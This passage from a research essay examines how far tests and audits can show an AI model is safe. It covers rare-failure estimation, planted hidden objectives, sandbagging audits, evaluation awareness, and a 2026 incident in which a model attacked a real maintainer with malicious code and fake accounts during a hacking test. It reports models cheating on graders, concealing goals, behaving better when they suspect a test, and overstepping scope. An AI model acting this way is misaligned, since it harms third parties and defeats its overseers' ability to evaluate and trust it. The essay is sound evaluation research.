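If a developer's justified confidence in the process rises from 50% to 99%, the amount of testing needed falls by two-thirds. If that confidence is misplaced, the model is 90 times as likely to be faulty as the developer thinks. Someone who tested many models would soon notice the mistake, because about 45% of them would fail instead of 1%, but someone who tests a single model and sees it pass would have no sign of it.

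The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how often faulty models fail. If they fail only once in 100 million conversations, 99.8% of them will pass 230,000 tests, and the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting another million. For one plausible-looking set of prior beliefs, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test did very little to justify the conclusion.

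Being fairly sure of a very low failure rate also provides less assurance than it seems to. Someone may be 99% sure that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, but if they are wrong, it could fail every time. In the worst case, the chance that the next conversation goes wrong is therefore just over 1%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for treating confidence in such claims formally, since experts' judgment will probably always play a part in them.

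### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three takes into account only whether the model answered safely, not how close it came to answering badly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger sample.

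Some invented numbers illustrate the forecast. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the riskiest in a thousand has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the exponent halves. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent often keeps shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then be at about 10<sup>−2</sup>, and the riskiest in 100,000 at about 10<sup>−1</sup>. Before seeing a single harmful answer, a developer could predict that one user in 100,000 will send a query that produces one about a tenth of the time. In practice, the method converts the probabilities of the ten riskiest queries in the sample to a suitable scale and fits a line to them.

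Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

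Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and its forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5. None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the new queries always came from the same source as the old ones. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to forecast across a millionfold increase, a thousand times the largest one in these experiments.

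### Making rare answers common

Measuring a low elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model made deliberately unsafe, by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They correct for the change by giving each harmful answer less weight according to how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it than the original was.

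For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 clean answers from the original would only have shown that the rate was below about one in 170. In experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

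Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per query can be misleading. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on 313 harmful requests. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even when all 10,000 answers to each are safe.

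Small changes in wording also had a large effect. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" The chance was 19% when it was asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the chance for others, even ones with the same meaning.

Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value statistics to forecast the risk from unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. But they split a set of reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%, so the unseen queries were mostly variations on the ones used for the forecast. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have.

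### Estimating from a model's internals

Sampling unusual answers works only if the unsafe version can produce them. Some researchers want to estimate the chance of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain why this might be possible in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For example, a model could output a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone who knows how the scrambling works can estimate that output's probability as one in 2<sup>256</sup>.

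Wu and Hilton tried several methods of estimating how often a language model, given random inputs, would choose a particular piece of text as its next output. They used models with one, two and four layers. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with about 4.3 billion runs, but each method could use only about 65,000.

One method records the model's internal state on many inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real states yield over four billion artificial ones, and counts how many of those would produce the output. The method assumes the two parts vary independently. It did better than ordinary sampling, but methods that searched for inputs producing the output did better still. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula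 fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, the input searches often found nothing, so their estimate was zero. The method that recombines internal states tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the rare output and makes variations of them. If one state in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

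This method's estimates were less biased than those from recombining states, but they varied more. It usually scored better when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more. For catastrophic failures, developers may therefore prefer recombining states, which overestimates the risk.

All these results are for tiny models and single pieces of text, which a developer could filter out. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further with a method that beats random sampling without using any samples, but only for simple networks with random, untrained weights. None of this work gives a reliable estimate of how often a large model would carry out a harmful plan over many steps.

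### When two questions are enough

Under strong enough assumptions, a very short test can show with certainty whether a robot is aligned. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that choose actions to maximise a reward. In one example, a robot crosses a grid of coloured squares. The tester's reward function gives 50 points for reaching the green goal and subtracts 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue (water) square. A robot is aligned if it always takes the best action according to this reward function.

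The robot's behaviour depends on its own three numbers for green, white and blue. The tester shows it two routes and asks which it prefers, and each answer rules out some combinations of numbers. Two well-chosen questions are enough here. The first checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and the second checks whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. Any robot that answers both correctly will take a best route from every square, so the tester doesn't have to test it from each one.

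Brown and colleagues prove that exact tests of this kind exist if the following assumptions hold:

- The robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses actions that maximise some reward function.
- Its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows, and the tester's own reward uses the same features.
- The tester can state that reward function exactly.
- The robot correctly reports its reward function, the future reward it expects, or which of two courses of action it prefers.

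They also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify a rational robot, to within a chosen margin, across infinitely many environments that share the same possible states and reward function. This theorem doesn't require known features, but the tester must be able to design both test environments and see everything the robot would do in them. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular situations, exact verification is impossible.

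The test works less well when people can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of routes. With simulated people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

For language models, the assumptions are a much bigger obstacle than the number of questions. Nobody has shown that a language model consistently maximises any reward function, let alone one built from features that a tester could list. A tester would also need some reason to trust a model's statements about its preferences.

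## How good are present evaluations at catching an unsafe model?

A clean test result means little if an unsafe model would probably have passed too. The chance of that depends on the evaluation's sensitivity and validity. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe models that the evaluation catches, so a sensitivity of 80% means a false pass rate of 20%. An evaluation is valid if models behave during it as they would in use. Without validity, even a perfect judge and millions of tests won't help, because the bad behaviour doesn't occur during the evaluation.

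An evaluation's sensitivity is hard to measure on ordinary models because nobody knows which of them are unsafe. Researchers therefore make some models unsafe on purpose and test whether auditors can find what is wrong.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks, and it began to exploit others. It seemed to have picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models, regardless of what users wanted, and after further training it would not disclose this aim.

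Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. One failure is weak evidence that this access made the difference. But Taylor and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

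People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour into four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one copy then received stronger training against confessing than the other.

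The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target at length, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table gives its average success rate with some of the tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations between the target and Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
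| Answers from a version of the target with internal activity adjusted to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A batch of answers whose first words another model had chosen | 51.6% |
| A batch of messages that the target wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| A batch of plain texts that the target continued | 58.0% |

For each of the last three techniques, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the target's outputs. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

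White-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal activity, helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Individual tools still made a large difference in some cases. The investigator detected one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that translates internal activity into plain language.

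Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that the investigator often had good evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A white-box tool highlighted internal activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tried the right one. They conclude that checking a guess is easy but coming up with the right guess is hard. Christiano and Wentworth's argument led to much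 the same conclusion, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

A stronger investigator would probably do better, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the best model even at the time. Still, AuditBench is a rare direct comparison of making with checking. Training reliably produced all 56 models. As with the semiprimes, the makers had the advantage of knowing the secret, so they could confirm that each model worked by running 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. An investigator who didn't know what to look for missed the behaviour most of the time.

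### What a clean audit is worth

We can use these rates to estimate how much an audit should change our confidence that a model is safe. Suppose half of all models have a hidden flaw, and an audit catches 58% of those and never flags a sound model. Out of 1,000 models, 500 are flawed, and 210 of these pass along with the 500 sound ones, so a model that passes still has about a 30% chance of being flawed. If the audit catches only 22% of flawed models, that chance is 44%, only slightly below the 50% before the audit.

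A pass would mean even less if auditors often raised false alarms, and AuditBench doesn't measure how often they do. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows that it is looking for one, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An agent that must make ten guesses about a sound model will make ten wrong ones, and somebody will have to check them. A fuller experiment would include models with no planted behaviour and count how often the auditor reports one.

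A single sensitivity figure can also hide large differences between flaws. With chat alone, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the animal welfare flaw in 37 runs and the agreement flaw in 41. A developer who wants to rule out the agreement flaw would learn little from an audit that is good at finding the animal welfare one.

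Software engineers check their tests with mutation testing. They deliberately put small bugs into a program and count how many the tests catch. If the tests miss a third of these bugs, it isn't very reassuring when the original program passes.

Developers could calibrate AI evaluations in the same way, by varying the kind of flaw and its strength. For instance, they could train models that agree with users' mistakes in 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of conversations, run the evaluation several times on each model, and plot how often it catches each one. When another model passes, they could also report, for example, that the evaluation catches this flaw nine times in ten once it affects 20% of conversations, and usually misses it below 5%.

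Calibrating an audit well requires many planted models. By the rule of three, an audit that caught all 56 AuditBench models could still have a false pass rate of about 5%. That assumes the 56 models are independent, but they contain only 14 different behaviours. If an audit that catches one version of a behaviour usually catches the others, the effective sample size is closer to 14, and the false pass rate could be as high as 19%.

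### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Calibration works only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may not hold, because their models acquired each behaviour through a short burst of training on a narrow topic, and other researchers have found that such training leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more thinly and harder to detect. In that case, tests with planted flaws would overstate how well audits work.

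Tests on planted flaws could also underestimate how well audits catch natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but a model with a natural flaw may not conceal it, and a few well-chosen questions might then expose it. Since nobody knows which planted models are most like future ones, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many types. This is sensible, but natural flaws may still be unlike every type tested.

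Planted flaws are more informative when an audit misses them than when it finds them. An audit that can't find a behaviour somebody deliberately trained into a model, even though the model shows it regularly, has a known weakness. Finding every planted flaw doesn't show how well an audit would find natural ones.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, the results will be too favourable, whether it is trying to deceive the testers or has just learned that requests of a certain kind call for extra caution.

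In 2025, models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models how likely it was that various transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

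Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. To see whether this affected its behaviour, researchers there looked for patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them. Misbehaviour increased in some of these experiments, though the model still compared well with earlier models. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seemed to depend on recognising them. The experiments don't show exactly how much, because suppressing a pattern may affect other things, and the model may recognise tests in ways the researchers didn't find.

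OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's models sometimes reasoned about whether they were in a test, and this reasoning made them less likely to take covert actions. (The work was part of an attempt to train such actions away, which a later section covers.)

In early 2026, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It found no glaring misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

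Evaluation awareness can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the same model recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained the protected answers. Its score in those cases didn't measure its research ability.

### What the newest models do

Anthropic now looks for awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then gave a score from 1 to 10 for how clearly the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

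| Model | Awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which was based only on what the model said. They are more worrying in one respect, since a score of 6 requires the awareness to have influenced what the model did. But as cheema complains, Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) gives almost no indication of how, or how much, behaviour changed. The 43% could include cases where the model suspected a test and refused a harmful request it would otherwise have granted, as well as cases where it went along with one because it assumed nobody could get hurt.

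peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides a rough measurement for one kind of behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. On a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat, it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after.

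This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits with another observation in the same post. On tasks designed to catch cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a task from a standard programming benchmark, whose weaknesses were accidental, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. If that is right, most of the apparent improvement came from Fable 5.2 recognising the tasks designed to catch cheating.

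### Two models that pass the same tests

Some people argue that no amount of care can fix this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem to that effect, and illustrates the idea with a robot that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always surround the safe bridge. In real use, they are there only half the time. Consider three robots:

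- One avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails.
- One has only learned to follow guardrails, and gets lost without them.
- One wants to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails.

All three robots pass every test, so we can't tell from the results which one is safe, which one is confused, and which one takes risks when the signs of a test are missing.

In the general version, a model's behaviour can depend on the conversation so far and on a signal z, which stands for anything that hints at whether the situation is a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

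1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on z.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested conversation and differently in some others.

So no test limited to those conversations can tell the two models apart. The tester's messages have the same probabilities for both models, and by the third assumption, so do the models' replies. Every possible test record is therefore equally likely under both, and nothing computed from the records can help identify which model was tested.

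The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two models match on everything the tester sees, the tester naturally can't distinguish them. The second assumption isn't needed because, as in Agarwal's argument about fast verifiers, two models can agree on every tested input and differ elsewhere even if neither can detect a test.

The first assumption is true of every real evaluation, since nobody can try every possible conversation. The third is plausible as a claim about which models could exist. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to follow the rules when the instructions made it obvious that it was being tested, and to behave differently otherwise, which shows that a real language model can work this way. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model, and the theorem doesn't address how likely that is.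 A developer with good reason to think such models are rare can still learn a lot from a test that finds no unsafe behaviour. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional and behavioural tests as useful evidence.

Evaluation awareness matters, but for a reason the theorem doesn't show. A tester can apply the rule of three to conversations picked at random from real use, as long as the model doesn't respond to signs of a test. Otherwise the rule no longer holds, because the model could behave safely in a test and unsafely when the same conversation happens in real use.

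The theorem also assumes a fixed set of tests, but testers can change it. For example, removing the guardrails from half of the test layouts would expose two of the three robots.

### How realistic would a test have to be?

A second result in the same paper is more useful, because it says how much damage a given amount of awareness can do. Let V be the largest possible difference, over all kinds of behaviour, between how likely the model is to do something in a test and in use. Let I be the amount of information that the model's surroundings carry about which of the two it is in, measured in units called nats. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

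V ≤ √(2I).

If the surroundings carry no information about whether the model is being tested, I is zero and the model can't behave differently in tests and real conversations. Suppose instead that a single clue appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations. Then I is about 0.02, so V is at most 0.2, and a model that misbehaves in 5% of tests could misbehave in up to 25% of real conversations.

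That is good enough for finding common problems but far from good enough for rare ones. To be sure that tests understate a failure rate by no more than one in a million, testers would have to match the clue's frequency in tests to its frequency in real use to within one in a million. Confirming that match by counting would take trillions of conversations. A real model also has many clues available, and nobody has listed most of them.

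The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to remove some of them. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test environment that imitates a programming assistant at work inside an AI company. To check its realism, researchers took tasks from the institute's own use of such an assistant and reran them in this environment. Three Anthropic models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals.

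The models could still recognise alignment tests when asked to, because of the tasks themselves. A test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to give it an opportunity to do so, which everyday programming seldom does. Making the setting more realistic doesn't remove that clue. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the three models, but they don't know how far to trust this result. They add that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

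### The July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI accidentally removed the problem of realism from one of its tests. The researchers had set several models the hacking challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet, which was standard practice at the time.

UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no connection to the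 test, spotted the malicious code and refused it.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" that belonged to the exercise. If it was honestly mistaken, telling it the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without an internet connection. In long tasks, a model regularly summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

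With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Only a section telling it outright not to attack made much difference, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. (With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

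This is a different kind of validity failure. Evaluators who only questioned Mythos 5 about the situation would have concluded that it recognized the attack as harmful and off limits. Five of the six other models compared also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It took a file of instructions for AI assistants in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. This is also a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the invalid arguments.

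### Why did the newer models attack less?

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, to put the model under some pressure to try something else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

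| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
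| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The perfect scores of the two models at the bottom are not reassuring by themselves. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected an attack to be too difficult, and a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 said that attacking would be wrong, but it belongs to a group of newer Anthropic models that often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

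Awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction, because a model may behave better if it suspects an alignment test, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and sees no victim. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up. Its 32% could therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions in any case.

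XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer Claude models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

Suppose that Mythos 5.1 was really no safer than Mythos 5, and would have attacked in 60% of runs if it had never suspected a test. Its suspicions would then have had to stop 99.5% of those attacks to bring the rate down to 0.3%. In the peralice experiment, telling Fable 5.2 about the benchmark stopped about 80% of its cheating, but telling Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, stopped only 7%. Cheating on a programming task is very different from attacking a stranger, so this is only a hint, but it would be surprising if awareness,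 rather than training, explained the whole drop.

Still, 0.3% may be a poor estimate of how Mythos 5.1 behaves when it suspects nothing. If awareness stopped nine out of ten attacks, the rate without it would be 3%, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. Measuring the effect directly would require experiments that vary only how much a model suspects, which is roughly what cheema asks Anthropic to report.

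Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it knew the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 gave that excuse in July, and it was false. Some models have made similar remarks in ordinary use. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore still important evidence, although good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knew what the test was for.

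Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June after its usual evaluations, and raised the estimate only after a test in which the internet connection was deliberately left on produced a result nobody expected.

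## Can the developer supply evidence that makes the check easy?

A regulator or customer can require the developer to supply a certificate with the model, meaning evidence that makes its safety easier to check. People who replied to Wentworth similarly wanted anyone who claims that a program halts to prove it. Without a certificate, an auditor has to find the model's flaws unaided, and auditors often miss them. Requiring one is the best reply to the claim that checking a model is harder than making one, and it works well for some ordinary software.

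### Programs that come with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to run a stranger's program safely. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker verifies the proof before the program runs, so the owner doesn't have to trust the stranger.

Suppose the program is a packet filter, which decides whether to keep each packet of data arriving from a network. Every packet has at least 64 bytes, and the policy lets the filter read only bytes 0 to 63. The filter reads byte 14, takes the number formed by its last four bits, multiplies it by four, and reads the byte at that position. The proof is that four bits form a number from 0 to 15, and four times 15 is 60, which is within the limit. If someone changed the program to multiply by five, the position could be as high as 75,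 and the checker would reject the proof.

In early experiments, a packet filter and its proof together took up 400 to 1,200 bytes, with the proof about three times as long as the code. A filter that passes the check complies with the policy on every packet. It may still keep the wrong packets, because the policy doesn't cover which packets to keep.

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence for each answer instead of for the whole program. Suppose a program has to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together, or else report that this is impossible. If it finds a seating plan, the plan is the certificate, and the host only has to check that each pair of enemies is at different tables. If no plan exists, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, and because their number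 is odd, the last would sit at the same table as the first, who is an enemy.

The host can trust a certified answer even if the program is full of bugs. This is useful because bugs can go undetected for a long time. The software library LEDA had a bug in its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and nobody noticed it for two years despite intensive use.

### Questions at random

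Both methods need a certificate that somebody can write down. Whether a model is safe on every input is a coNP question, and no known type of certificate is always short for such questions. An interactive proof avoids the need for one by letting a weak verifier ask a powerful but untrusted prover random questions. The verifier should accept a true claim and almost always reject a false one no matter how the prover answers.

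For example, a controller might have only two on/off sensors, x and y, and fail when both are on. The product xy is 1 for the bad setting and 0 for the other three, so summing it over all four settings counts the bad ones. The true count is 1, but the prover claims it is 0. The verifier does all its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime of about a million.

1. The verifier asks for the sum of xy over y = 0 and y = 1, as a formula in x. The honest answer is x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim. So the prover lies and sends the formula 0.
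2. The verifier replaces x with a random number r. The prover is now committed to the claim that ry, summed over y = 0 and y = 1, is 0.
3. The verifier asks for ry as a formula in y, and the prover has to lie again and sends 0. The verifier replaces y with another random number s and works out rs itself. The result is 0 only if r or s is 0, which has a chance of about two in a million.

Other lies do no better. The verifier accepts only formulas for straight lines, and a false line crosses the true one at most once.

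The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this idea to every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These include every coNP question, so a prover could in principle convince a verifier that a model has no bad inputs without supplying a short certificate or making the verifier try every input.

The prover still has to add up values over every setting, which might be feasible for the 2<sup>59</sup> settings of the press controller, but not for the 2<sup>800</sup> possible inputs of a hundred characters. The method also needs a formula for what counts as bad. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem doesn't carry over to questions that depend on a black box, such as human judgment or the contents of the web.

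### Is the model as good as it could be?

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who wants $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% by testing the model on a modest sample. It is harder to find out whether another model of the same kind would have reached 95%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this problem PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning. The verifier should accept a model h only if

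error of h ≤ lowest error of any rule in the class + ε,

where the class is a stated set of possible rules and ε is a small margin. The seller can help by proving that no rule in the class does much better.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns more than some threshold t, and the seller claims that every choice of t is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. As evidence, the seller says that a tenth of applicants earn under $30,000 and would repay, and another tenth earn over $50,000 and wouldn't. If t is below $50,000, the bank lends to everyone in the second group. Otherwise, it turns away everyone in the first group. Either way, it is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. The bank can check the sizes of the two groups with a small sample, which is much less work than searching for the best t.

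How much data this saves depends on the class. Let d be the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. For a fixed margin, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the following:

| Class of rules | Examples needed to learn | Examples needed to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Any class known to contain a perfect rule | At least about d | A number that doesn't depend on d |
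| d thresholds side by side | About d | About √d |
| A class built to be hard to verify | About d | About d |

When d is a million, √d is only 1,000. (The result for thresholds lets the model's error be up to about twice the lowest possible.) In the hard cases for the last class, every rule is wrong about exactly half of the possible inputs. To find the best rule, the verifier has to learn which of these halves comes up least often, and the seller can't reduce the amount of data this takes.

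A verifier can also rely on a simpler kind of data than the seller does. For a broad group of functions that includes decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier needs only random examples, while the seller chooses which inputs to ask about. Researchers believe that learning these functions from random examples alone is very hard. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends such results to more classes. But Shafer reports that, for every class, a verifier needs at least about √d examples unless it knows that a nearly perfect rule exists.

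These theorems give cases where checking a model takes less data than training one. But the verifier establishes only that the model's average error is close to the lowest in its class. A model that meets that standard, even the best one in the class, can still do something terrible on a rare input.

### Helping an auditor count failures

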